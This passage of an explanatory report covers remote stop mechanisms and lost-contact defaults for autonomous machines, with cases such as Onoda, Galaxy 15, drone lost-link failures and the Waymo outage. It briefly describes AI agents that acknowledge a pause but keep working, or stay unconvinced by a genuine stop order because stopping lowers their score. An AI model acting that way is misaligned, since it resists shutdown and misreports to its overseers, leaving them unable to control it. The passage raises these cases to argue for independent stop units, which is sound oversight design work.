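Someone also has to keep the keys safe. Tow and Arce list the need for training and for locked cabinets or controlled rooms, and NASA teams needed approval from headquarters before they could test the receivers. If an operator loses the only private key, nobody can stop the machine by radio. Keeping a spare in another building prevents this but gives thieves a second place to steal a key.

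If a thief copies the key, the operator must tell the machine to stop trusting it and accept a replacement. A separate recovery key, which the operator keeps offline, should sign that message, or the thief could use the stolen key to lock out the operator. A disconnected machine may not receive the message for weeks, and will accept the thief's commands until it does. Keys that expire limit the damage, but a machine whose keys have all expired can't accept any stop order. At least one key should therefore outlast the machine's permission to run.

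### Hiroo Onoda and the leaflets

A recipient can also reject a genuine order. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to sabotage its airstrip and pier, and never to surrender. In October 1945, he and three other soldiers saw a leaflet announcing that the war had ended in August. They took it for Allied propaganda, reasoning that nobody would still be shooting at them if the war were over. Aircraft then dropped a surrender order from a Japanese general. They studied it and decided it was forged. In 1952 they dismissed letters and photographs from their families as a trick.

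Onoda kept fighting until March 1974. He surrendered only after his former commander, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, flew to the island and relieved him of duty in person. By then Onoda and his men had allegedly killed as many as 30 civilians.

The leaflets were true, but the enemy could have printed them. Onoda's superiors had given him no way to recognise a genuine recall, and he ended up accepting an order only from Taniguchi. If Taniguchi had died in the war, perhaps nobody could have recalled Onoda.

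Onoda may not have been deceived. The historian Beatrice Trefalt doubts that he was unaware of the war's end, since he had newspapers and a transistor radio. The ghostwriter of his memoir later wrote that he knew the war was over. Authentication helps when a recipient can't tell whether an order is real, but not when the recipient has a reason to remain unconvinced, as an agent might if stopping lowers its score. The stop unit should therefore check the message with a fixed calculation, regardless of whether the agent believes the message.

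### False stops and missed stops

The Global Hawk made a false stop because it obeyed an order not meant for it. Onoda's case was a missed stop, in which a genuine order had no effect. Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Suppose each of a machine's channels has a 70% chance of delivering a genuine order and a 1% chance of producing a false one during a mission, and that the channels fail independently.

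| Rule for stopping | Missed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 30% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 9% | 2% |
| Both of two channels | 51% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three channels | 22% | 0.03% |

With two channels, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. A third channel allows a rule that makes both errors less likely than with a single channel, but it requires more equipment. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a jammer or a storm often affects several channels at once.

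The choice depends on what stopping does. The false signal destroyed the Global Hawk because flight termination is meant to bring down a runaway aircraft before it reaches people. If the signal had told the aircraft to circle and wait, the mistake would have wasted some fuel. A machine can also respond to a doubtful message in a limited way, much as a submarine responds to a bellringer. If the pumping station received a damaged or unsigned stop order, it could slow its pumps and leave the receiver on until a properly signed one arrived. A prankster could exploit this, but only to slow the pumps.

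### Two generals and one stop order

Even if the receiver works perfectly, the sender doesn't know whether the order arrived. Computer scientists call a harder version of this the coordinated attack problem, or two generals problem. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two divisions of an army on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

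General A sends General B a message proposing that they attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that B received it, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guaranteed one after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest number that works. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. A smaller number would therefore have worked, which contradicts the assumption. The number can't be zero either, because B would then never hear of the attack.

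Making some choices at random reduces the risk of disagreement, but only slowly. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study protocols in which participants do this while an adversary blocks messages without seeing those choices. The best known protocol keeps the chance of disagreement to 1 in R after R rounds of messages, and they prove that no protocol can do better. A hundred rounds would still leave a 1% risk under the worst pattern of lost messages.

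A stop order is an easier problem because it only has to arrive once, and the machine can stop without confirmation that the sender knows it has stopped. If each transmission has a 30% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that all fail is about 3% after ten attempts and less than 0.1% after twenty. If a jammer stays on for the whole period, the attempts are no longer independent, and repeating the order achieves nothing until the jamming stops.

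The Naval Submarine League compares submarine command to commercial radio, which farmers used for weather and price reports. Hundreds of listeners acted on the same broadcast without acknowledging it. One-way broadcasting works if the sender can tolerate not knowing who has heard, but not if the next step is dangerous unless the machine has stopped, such as sending a repair crew among its moving parts. In that case, the sender needs a reply or a direct look at the machine, and should treat it as running until one of these confirms that it has stopped.

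### Who else could use the stop?

A remote stop is also a target for attackers and a source of power for whoever controls it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the US chip company Nvidia over concerns that outsiders could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that such a mechanism existed. The following month, it opposed proposals to require one in a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, pointing out that its chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Nvidia called such controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

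Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but the security argument doesn't depend on its motives. If a manufacturer builds the same switch into millions of chips, one stolen key could disable them all. However, the proposals Nvidia described were for controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, which is very different from an owner installing a stop on a pumping station and holding the key.

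The US government has raised a similar concern about its own suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions. The same clause covers material changes made without the government's knowledge and approval. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether a vendor could keep an off switch with government approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

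The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It objects to a supplier having that power over the military, not to stopping AI systems. This is relevant to arrangements like the one OpenAI described in February, since a company that hosts a model in its own cloud can usually cut off access.

Designers can meet much of this objection by splitting the authority to stop. If a stop order needs signatures from any two of three people, one stolen key isn't enough to halt the machine, and one lost key doesn't prevent a stop. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 10% chance of being unavailable, this arrangement cuts the risk of a forged stop from 5% to 0.7%, and the risk that nobody can order a genuine one from 10% to 2.8%. Ordering a stop takes longer, though, because a second person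 has to be reached.

Local keys deal with the worry about suppliers, because the buyer creates the keys after delivery and the manufacturer never has a copy. The buyer still has to trust that the manufacturer left no other way in. Local keys also remove a safeguard, because a supplier that discovers a customer misusing its system can no longer stop the system.

A stop unit that can halt a machine but not steer it also limits what someone can do with a stolen key. The key to a full command link would let a thief redirect a vehicle or aim its weapon, whereas a halt-only key allows only a false stop, which a jammer can often cause without any key. But a false stop can be disastrous for an aircraft in flight or a radar that controllers are using, so these systems need a safe state other than switching off. Each machine in a large fleet also needs its own key so that one stolen key can't halt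 them all, although the owner then has to send a separate order to each machine.

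## What should it signal, and when may it stay silent?

An operator who sends a stop order to a distant machine needs to know whether the order worked. An acknowledgement is a reply to that order, whereas a heartbeat is a signal the machine sends regularly, whether or not anyone has sent an order. People near the machine need a notice that it is acting alone, with instructions for stopping it. The machine's owner, and sometimes an accident investigator, also needs a record of what it did while out of contact, but this record can arrive later.

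| Signal | What its arrival shows | What its absence may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The order reached the component that replied | The order or the reply got lost, or the machine ignored the order |
| Heartbeat | The transmitter was working when the message left | The link failed, the machine is destroyed, or it no longer listens or reports |
| Notice to people nearby | The machine is acting alone, and people can try to stop it | A person is in control, or the notice has failed |
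| Later record | What the machine's sensors and software registered | The machine is lost, its memory overflowed, or someone deleted entries |

An acknowledgement is most useful if it comes from the component that stops the machine. In the tests of interruption failure described earlier, an agent could acknowledge a pause and keep working. A stop unit could send one message when it accepts an order and another when a sensor shows that the machine has stopped. At the pumping station, the sensor could measure the current in the pump motors.

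### What an operator can infer from silence

The most dangerous explanation for silence is that the machine is still running but no longer responds to commands. A single missed heartbeat is weak evidence of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 100 silences, 95 come from a broken link, four from a destroyed machine and one from a machine that is still running but neither responds to commands nor reports. If nine in ten of the remaining link faults clear up each day, the chance that a silence is the dangerous kind is 7% after one day and 17% after two. This chance grows whenever ordinary faults clear up faster than serious ones. An operator can use such estimates to decide in advance when to send someone to look.

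The fault may also lie with the people who are supposed to receive the signal. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Changes to MCA's 2002 SOLAS V Publication* includes guidance on ship tracking, with examples of reports that fail to arrive through no fault of the ship. In one example, a data centre withholds reports because of a financial dispute with another data centre. Governments are asked not to penalise the ship in such cases.

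### Galaxy 15

On 5 April 2010, the television satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat. By mid-May, Intelsat had sent it between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success, according to SatNews' *Galaxy 15 'Zombiesat' Gone Wrong* (2010). The satellite had also stopped sending telemetry, data about its own condition, but its communications equipment stayed on and rebroadcast any signals it received in its frequency band. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011), a presentation to a United Nations committee, compared the satellite to an open microphone.

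Galaxy 15 drifted past more than a dozen working satellites, whose operators had to plan around its signals. On 6 December it caused a brief outage in a feed of US weather data. Clark (2010) reported in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* that engineers had expected the satellite to lose its orientation towards Earth in August, drain its battery and reset, but that this took until December. The satellite reset on 23 December and soon began accepting commands again. Intelsat blamed an electrostatic discharge that had disrupted the onboard software.

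Anyone who monitored only the broadcast signal would have thought the satellite was healthy. The missing telemetry was a better guide, though it couldn't show whether the satellite was still receiving commands. A heartbeat is more informative if it depends on the components that a stop order needs. For example, each heartbeat could include the number of the last valid message the stop unit accepted. If the operator sends test message 412 and the next heartbeat contains that number, the receiver was working when the message arrived. If later heartbeats still contain 411, the machine may no longer be receiving messages, even though it is transmitting.

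This also helps with the machine's side of the two generals problem. The machine can't confirm that its acknowledgement arrived, but each later heartbeat repeats it. A matching number still proves only that the stop unit can receive messages, and a broken brake or valve could prevent a stop.

*Space services*, an article of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) Radio Regulations, requires satellites to carry "devices to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand", meaning by an order sent over radio. This applies whenever the regulations require a satellite to stop transmitting, and the rule doesn't require the satellite to stop doing anything else. In its circular *Cessation of emissions* (2003), the ITU reminded operators of the rule because some designs might not include such a device. Guidance from the International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019) adds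 that good engineering practice requires the off control to work independently of all other systems.

A device that waits for a command doesn't help if the satellite can't receive one. The US version of the rule, *Cessation of emissions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also allows satellites to rely on timers or limited battery life. Intelsat and the manufacturer chose a timer after the 2010 failure. According to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (2011), new software would shut down the communications equipment if no specific ground command arrived for 21 days.

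The timer was probably used in August 2022, when Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15 again. In a filing quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022), the company said the equipment would switch itself off if no command arrived by 31 August. The equipment went silent that day, although the satellite kept drifting. Via Satellite (2022) reported that engineers had shut it down, while Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) attributed the silence to the automatic shutdown. Seradata's account fits the filing better. The unwanted transmissions lasted about three weeks, compared with almost nine months in 2010.

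### What drones and ships must transmit

Drones in US airspace must generally identify themselves by radio. A drone with built-in identification must broadcast from take-off to shutdown, according to *Operating Requirement* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The message includes the drone's position and speed, its serial number or a temporary session ID, the location of its control station and whether there is an emergency, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Most personal wireless devices can receive the broadcast, according to Rupprecht Law's *Remote identification*.

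Someone nearby can therefore find the pilot, but the required message doesn't include whether the drone is flying by itself or how to stop it. If the pilot has lost contact with the drone, finding the control station may not help. If the broadcast fails, the rule requires the person at the controls to land the drone as soon as practicable, which they can do only with a working link. A drone that is out of contact would have to detect the fault and land by itself.

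Regulators allow some drones to fly without identification equipment. For example, a drone may do so inside an officially recognised area if the pilot also stays there and can see the drone throughout the flight. In effect, direct observation within a known boundary replaces the signal.

Ships broadcast their identity and position to other vessels and coastal authorities through the automatic identification system (AIS). The UN's shipping agency, the IMO, says in *AIS transponders* that ships fitted with AIS must keep it on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. Warships are exempt. In *Regulatory framework for AIS going dark and switching off*, IUMI, an association of marine insurers, recognises hiding from pirates as a legitimate reason to switch it off.

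Many ships also report to governments through a separate long-range tracking system. The regulation reproduced by the Maritime and Coastguard Agency requires the ship to transmit only its identity, its position and the time of that position. The equipment must be able to send this information automatically every six hours and on request. A ship's flag state can receive the reports wherever the ship is, while other governments have more limited access.

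A captain may switch off long-range tracking in exceptional circumstances if leaving it on would endanger the ship, but only for the shortest possible time. The captain must promptly tell the flag state and log the reason and the period it was off. The Government of Canada's *Long-Range Identification and Tracking of Vessels Regulations* (2020) set the same limits on switching off.

A ship hiding from pirates could therefore turn off its public broadcast and still report to its government. An autonomous ship might lose contact with the person who would make that decision, so it would need a similar distinction and rules for going silent built in. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which took effect in July, is non-mandatory and excludes warships. Neither it nor the AIS rule settles what a military vessel should transmit.

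### The case for silence

Any radio transmission can give away the transmitter's position. Acknowledging a stop order is especially risky because the vehicle then stays where an enemy may have detected it. A vehicle that can travel at 10 km/h and keeps moving could be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres six hours after it is detected.

Saving power is a weaker reason for silence. A 10-watt transmitter uses 240 watt-hours a day if it is always on, but only about 0.13 if it sends a two-second message every hour. That is a sixth of what the receiver in the earlier example used by listening for two minutes an hour. Some transmitters need much more power, but for many machines, saving power is a reason to transmit briefly rather than not at all.

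Privacy is mainly a reason to limit what the messages contain. An agent in a clinic can report that it is running without sending any patient records. But if the agent sent an encrypted message whenever it opened a record, an outsider could estimate the number of patients by counting messages. Sending a heartbeat of fixed length at fixed times avoids this.

### Quieter ways to report

A short transmission gives an enemy less time to detect it, but doesn't prevent detection. German submarines in the Second World War sent very short coded messages, and Allied direction finders still located some of the submarines. Brief transmissions suit a machine that is saving power or facing a poorly equipped enemy, but they are risky when a single detection could be fatal.

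A moving vehicle can also save its report and send it after leaving the area. A stopped vehicle has to transmit from where it is, though at sea it might release a buoy that transmits some hours later. With either delay, the operator waits longer and, until the report is due, can infer almost nothing from silence about whether the vehicle obeyed.

Reporting only on request saves power, and each reply to a new request shows that the machine's receiver works. But an enemy could forge a request to make the machine reveal itself. Requests therefore need the same authentication as stop orders, and the machine should limit how often it answers. If jamming blocks a request, the operator again can't tell why the machine is silent.

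A machine can keep a sealed log without transmitting anything by radio. It encrypts each entry with its owner's public key, so someone who captures the machine can't read the earlier entries. The owner reads the log when the machine returns. The log helps the owner work out what happened, but it can't help anyone decide whether to intervene during the mission, and it may be lost with the machine. Designers also need to make the log tamper-resistant.

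The log should show when the machine began acting alone and what it did. IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a proposal submitted before the code's adoption, called for ships to record automatically when they entered a degraded state or began a fallback response, and to keep these records on board and at the remote operations centre, as appropriate. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest the AI should also flag decisions it made with incomplete information, such as rerouting a ship without a weather report, so that a person can check them after contact resumes.

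On long missions, the machine should keep its log until someone has collected and copied it. The adopted shipping code calls for systems to preserve data for at least 30 days and make it available to investigators, according to da Luz in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. A vehicle away for three months could meet that minimum and still overwrite the data investigators need.

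### The minimum for each cause of disconnection

If sea water, mountains or the position of a planet blocks contact, the machine may delay its acknowledgement but should not skip it. It should store the acknowledgement and send it with its log at the next opportunity. Operators should know when to expect contact and treat a missed contact as a warning. The pumping station could send its heartbeat during the 09:00 satellite window, and a printed notice at the gate could give the location of the stop button and a telephone number.

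After an equipment failure, a machine that doesn't need to stay hidden should keep transmitting and try any backup channel, even if it receives nothing, because its transmitter may still work. A jammed machine may also be able to send reports when it can't receive orders. For example, a jammer near a drone interferes with its receiver but not its transmitter, so a distant base can still receive the drone's reports. Unless secrecy matters more, the drone should report that it has lost contact and repeat its last acknowledgement.

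A system that its owners have isolated for privacy or security can acknowledge a stop with a local screen or light, since the person who pressed the button is usually standing beside it. If someone elsewhere also needs to know, a one-way connection can send out a heartbeat without letting any message in, and the detailed log can stay on site.

The owner may waive the acknowledgement entirely only during deliberate radio silence, and only while a transmission would put the machine or people at serious risk. The machine must still listen for stop orders. In place of an acknowledgement, its permission to run should lapse at a known time, and the operator should arrange a later check, such as an aerial search or an agreed meeting point. Everyone should keep clear of the machine until that check. A sealed log can record when the machine received the order and when it stopped, for later review.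 The owner should not waive the acknowledgement if the machine's permission has no end and nobody can check on it.

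## What should it do when contact is lost?

A machine that loses contact will still do something, even if it only continues what it was doing when the last message arrived. Its designers can choose this default behaviour in advance or leave it to chance. The usual choices range from continuing the task to self-destruction. Each depends on conditions that may no longer hold once contact is lost.

| Default behaviour | What it assumes | When it is dangerous |
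|---|---|---|
| Continue | The plan still fits the situation, and there is fuel or power to finish | The orders are out of date, or the machine is faulty |
| Continue with fewer permitted actions | Designers can separate essential actions from risky ones | An emergency requires a forbidden action, or a permitted one does the harm |
| Hold position | Power to wait, a known position, and space that nobody else needs | Traffic needs the space, or waiting uses up the fuel for the trip home |
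| Return | Fuel, a working engine, correct navigation and a clear route | Navigation has failed, or an enemy is watching the route |
| Land or park | A safe place within reach, and sensors that can recognise it | The machine is above a crowd, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing |
| Shut down | The process can stop without harm | People depend on the machine, or it is in the air |
| Destroy itself | Nobody is nearby, and the link is not coming back | The loss was brief, or debris could hit someone |

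Stopping can be the most harmful response, even though it seems cautious. A ventilator that loses the hospital network should keep its last settings and sound an alarm, because the patient may die within minutes if it shuts down. A driverless car that loses contact on a railway crossing should drive off the tracks before it stops. A pump that cools a chemical reactor may have to run for hours after the reaction has ended.

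Continuing can go wrong more slowly. Hiroo Onoda was in effect ordered to carry on by default, with no time limit, and he did so for almost thirty years.

### Aircraft that should have come home

Drones have some of the most detailed civil rules for lost contact. The US procedure for air traffic controllers comes from the FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the Federal Aviation Administration, the country's aviation regulator. It counts the link as lost if either the uplink or the downlink fails. The drone's transponder, which identifies it on radar, may then switch to code 7400, and the drone follows a route that its operator programmed before the flight. At a minimum, the plan should include:

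- a route and altitudes,
- points where the drone circles,
- communications procedures, and
- places to end the flight deliberately if recovery isn't feasible.

Controllers look up the plan, make room for the drone and handle any departure from the plan under their emergency rules. Some aircraft, including the Global Hawk, send code 7600 instead, which crewed aircraft use for a radio failure.

The notice expired in 2017, but the FAA had added its text to the standing order for controllers. PointSixtyFive's *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, an unofficial copy of a later version of the order, has the same minimum contents. The latest change to the order took effect on 9 July 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

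A broader US rule, Part 108, is unfinished. It would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, with aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds. Operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage, prepare procedures for lost communications and report any loss of control or communication, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The reports would be useful because they would show how often drones follow their plans. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December.

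Returning to base is a popular default because it puts the aircraft where people can deal with it. It also requires more of the aircraft than almost any other default. On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched a Shadow, a 450-pound US Army surveillance drone, and lost contact with it soon afterwards. The Army searched nearby, failed to find it and concluded it had probably broken up. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree outside Denver with a wing missing. It had flown about 630 miles, although its ground station could control it only within 77 miles, according to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military.

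The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point when the link fails. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for uncrewed systems, told the newspaper that this function might have failed and that the drone might have kept to its last heading. Radar data show a sharp turn north after the drone crossed into New Mexico, which fits poorly with a fixed heading. The Army was still investigating when the newspaper reported this, so the cause remains uncertain. Whatever the cause, the drone had no working second default. A simple timer in a separate stop unit could have ended the flight over empty desert. Instead, the Shadow crossed mountains at 12,000 feet or more and came down near a large city.

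The Navy had a similar failure on 2 August 2010 with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter flying from a base in Maryland. Its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew about 32 km in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington, as FlightGlobal reported. The Navy blamed a software anomaly. It said the helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Commanders considered shooting it down, according to Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010).

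The helicopter's return function had failed, but the aircraft could still accept orders, so the operator regained control by switching to another ground control station. A system should therefore keep listening for orders throughout its default behaviour, including on channels other than the one that failed.

A return plan can also fail when the software works correctly. In April 2006, a US border patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Investigators found that the pilot had switched control consoles without matching the position of a lever, which cut off the fuel. Not realising this, the pilot turned off the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-link procedure, which began with a climb. Without an engine, the drone could only descend. Controllers expected it to return to the airfield at 15,000 feet, as it had in earlier losses of contact, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity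 Nogales USA, 2006*. A drone should check that it can carry out its default procedure before starting it, and should have a fallback that relies on fewer working systems, such as gliding to an empty area.

### Stopping where other people need the space

Driverless cars usually stop when they can't continue a trip. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls the goal a minimal risk condition. Its voluntary standard J3016, last revised in 2021, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, use the same concept and require vehicles to be able to reach that condition by themselves.

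A stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stalled in the streets. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited and added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in groups.

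By this account, the main problem was too few people to answer the cars' questions, rather than lost signal. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also hit cellular networks. Some cars may therefore have lost their links too. A car waiting at a junction is in much the same position either way. It follows the rule from the earlier off-switch example, which is to stop when no reply comes, and that rule works badly when thousands of questions arrive at once. Axios pointed out that hundreds of stopped robotaxis would be a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire.

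Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Someone might have had to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is hard if the company's system handles each car separately. A default that is safe for one machine can be unsafe for a fleet, because the same event triggers it in every machine at once.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should mean fewer needless halts, but also more crossings that no person has checked. The 7,000 successful crossings support the change, though they came from a day when the cars could still request a human check at doubtful junctions. Programming cars to clear the junction before they wait would be more cautious, because it would reduce the harm of a halt without removing the check.

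A vehicle that stops its engine at sea drifts. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network cut off two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats during a test, and they drifted off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, describes Starlink as a single point of failure. Earlier tests of the boats also had connection trouble. In April, Starlink struggled with the amount of data needed to control several vehicles at once.

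The outage did no reported damage, and waiting an hour in open water was probably tolerable. But a one-knot current carries a drifting boat almost two kilometres in an hour, which matters in a shipping lane or near rocks. To hold position, the boat needs its engine, fuel and a navigation signal. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's low cost and wide coverage outweigh the risk of an outage. That supports using Starlink, but it doesn't remove the need for a second channel or a better default than drifting.

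The IMO's code for autonomous ships lets designers choose what a ship does when it loses contact. They have to define the conditions in which the ship may operate and the fallback states it enters when it can't stay within those conditions. Depending on the ship and the water, it might hold position, anchor or sail slowly to a sheltered area. The code is voluntary, but the IMO plans a mandatory version for 2032.

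The EU Machinery Regulation is stricter about machines such as driverless tractors and construction vehicles. Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a distance and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The person doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. On a strict reading, a tractor would have to stop working whenever it entered a valley without a signal. The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Until then the Machinery Directive remains in force, and it already requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Stopping is a sensible default for a tractor in a field because it can safely stand still and the work can wait.

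### Deciding that contact is lost

Railways define the timeout exactly. On lines with the radio-based European Train Control System, a control centre sends each train permission to travel over a stretch of track. The European Union Agency for Railways defines the timeout, *T_NVCONTACT*, as the maximum time without a safe message from the centre before the train reacts. The definition is part of a 2019 EU regulation that is still in force, but the managers of each rail network set the value. DB Netz (2022), which then ran most of Germany's network, chose 40 seconds, after which the train automatically applies its service brakes. The European specification also allows a network to choose an emergency stop or no reaction.

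The 40 seconds start when the centre creates a message, not when the train receives it. If a message spends ten seconds in a congested network, the train has only 30 seconds left. A stream of old messages therefore can't keep the train running.

At 300 km/h, a train covers 3.3 km during a timeout of only 40 seconds. If it then brakes at 0.5 m/s², it needs another 167 seconds and 6.9 km to stop, so it stops almost three and a half minutes after losing contact. This delay is acceptable mainly because the train must stay on track that the centre has already cleared for it. The signalling system also keeps other trains away once it has stopped. Stopping in a long tunnel with a fire on board would still be dangerous, so the nearest place to stop isn't always the best.

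The train's timeout covers only messages in one direction. A machine can also detect a broken downlink if the operator includes in each message the number of the last report received. Without this, a drone could fly on normally while its pilot receives nothing from it.

A machine can also check whether the link is really lost before it abandons its task. It can test its own receiver, try a backup channel and check whether nearby machines still have contact. A drone can climb in case a hill is blocking the signal. These checks need their own deadline, because a machine that keeps checking is in effect continuing its task.

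Since most gaps are short, a staged response avoids overreacting to them. A battery-powered drone could go through these steps:

1. After a few seconds without a valid message, it continues along its route but starts nothing new, such as dropping a parcel.
2. When the timeout expires, it circles at an agreed height, changes its transponder code and tries other channels.
3. When its battery falls to the level it needs for the trip home plus a reserve, it returns.
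4. If it can't reach its base, it lands at the nearest prepared site, or ends its flight over an empty area if it can't reach one.

The third step depends on a calculation that has to be right for that day's conditions. Suppose the drone has 40 minutes of battery left, needs 12 to fly home at 15 metres per second and must keep five in reserve. It can then circle for 23 minutes. A headwind of five metres per second lengthens the trip home to 18 minutes and leaves only 17 for circling. If the drone still circled for 23 minutes, it would use up its reserve and could come down short of its base.

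When contact returns, a stop order should take effect immediately, even if it is the first valid message for hours. Resuming should require more, because a weak link may come and go many times in a minute, and a machine that switched back and forth with it would be hard to predict. The machine should wait until the link has been steady for a set time, report its condition and what it did, and then wait for an explicit order to resume. It should also discard orders that expired while it was out of contact. The Nogales crash is a reason for the person taking over to first compare the settings on the console with those on the aircraft.

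Some systems can recover contact on a schedule, without having to detect that they have lost it. On 21 July 2023, NASA engineers sent Voyager 2 a series of commands that accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe, 19.9 billion kilometres away, could neither receive normal commands nor return data. It kept operating by default, but it also resets its orientation several times a year to point the antenna at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA Mission Update* (2023).

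The engineers regained contact before the scheduled reset. On 1 August, several antennas on Earth together picked up a faint signal showing that the probe was still working. A station in Australia then transmitted an especially strong command telling the probe to turn its antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the reply took just as long. Data began to arrive on 4 August. Because of the scheduled reset, the team could try the command knowing that if it failed, they would probably have to wait only ten more weeks. Continuing was a good choice for Voyager because it couldn't hit anything or hurt anyone. A machine closer to people could use scheduled resets without continuing its work when it lost contact. For example, it could point its antenna at a satellite every hour, whether or not it had detected a fault.

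### When a jammer chooses the moment

An adversary who knows what a machine does after losing contact can trigger that behavior by jamming its signal. A machine that parks may block an ambulance. One that holds position becomes an easy target or circles until it runs out of fuel. One that lands can be captured, and one that returns may lead an enemy to its base. If a fleet self-destructs on losing contact, an enemy can destroy it for the price of some radio equipment. Jamming a machine that continues its task gives the enemy less, unless the owner was about to call it back.

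Jamming is more useful to an attacker when combined with false navigation signals. In December 2011, Iran displayed a US stealth drone, an RQ-170, that it had captured largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base. US officials blamed a malfunction, and outside specialists doubted parts of the Iranian account, but the method is at least plausible for a drone that relies on unprotected satellite navigation. A return function therefore needs a second source of position, such as motion sensors or a camera that compares the ground with a stored map.

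Making the default less predictable also helps. If a drone picks one of two routes home at random, an enemy who can watch only one will miss it half the time. It could also fly to an intermediate point instead of its base, so that anyone who follows it learns less. But in civil airspace, predictability keeps other aircraft safe, and the FAA wants controllers to have each lost-link plan in its simplest form. Operators can meet both needs by choosing the route before each flight and telling the controllers but not the public.

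A drone can also regain contact by moving. Jamming weakens with distance, so a drone could retrace its route to the last place where contact was good. This uses less fuel than flying all the way home and gives the operator a chance to decide what happens next. Retracing the route works badly against a jammer that moves with the drone or covers a whole region.

Designers can reasonably compare defaults by their average harm when contact is lost through breakdowns, which happen at random moments. If someone might jam the signal, designers should instead compare the harm at the worst moment, because an adversary will wait for it. Stopping a delivery robot usually inconveniences one customer, but a jammer could stop fifty robots on the road to a hospital. Weapons also raise the question of whether limits set in advance can replace a stop order.

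### A rule for choosing

The choice between continuing and halting depends on three quantities. H is the harm done by a needless halt. U is the harm if the machine continues when a person with a working link would have stopped it. The chance that a person would have stopped it is p. Continuing then has an expected harm of p × U, and halting has one of (1 − p) × H. Halting does less harm on average when

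p > H / (H + U).

For a driverless crop sprayer, a needless halt delays some work, which might count as a harm of 1, while spraying someone on a footpath might count as 200. The sprayer should therefore stop if the chance that something is wrong is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. For a ventilator, a needless halt might count as 1,000 and an hour on outdated settings as 10. The threshold is then about 99%, so the ventilator should almost never stop by itself.

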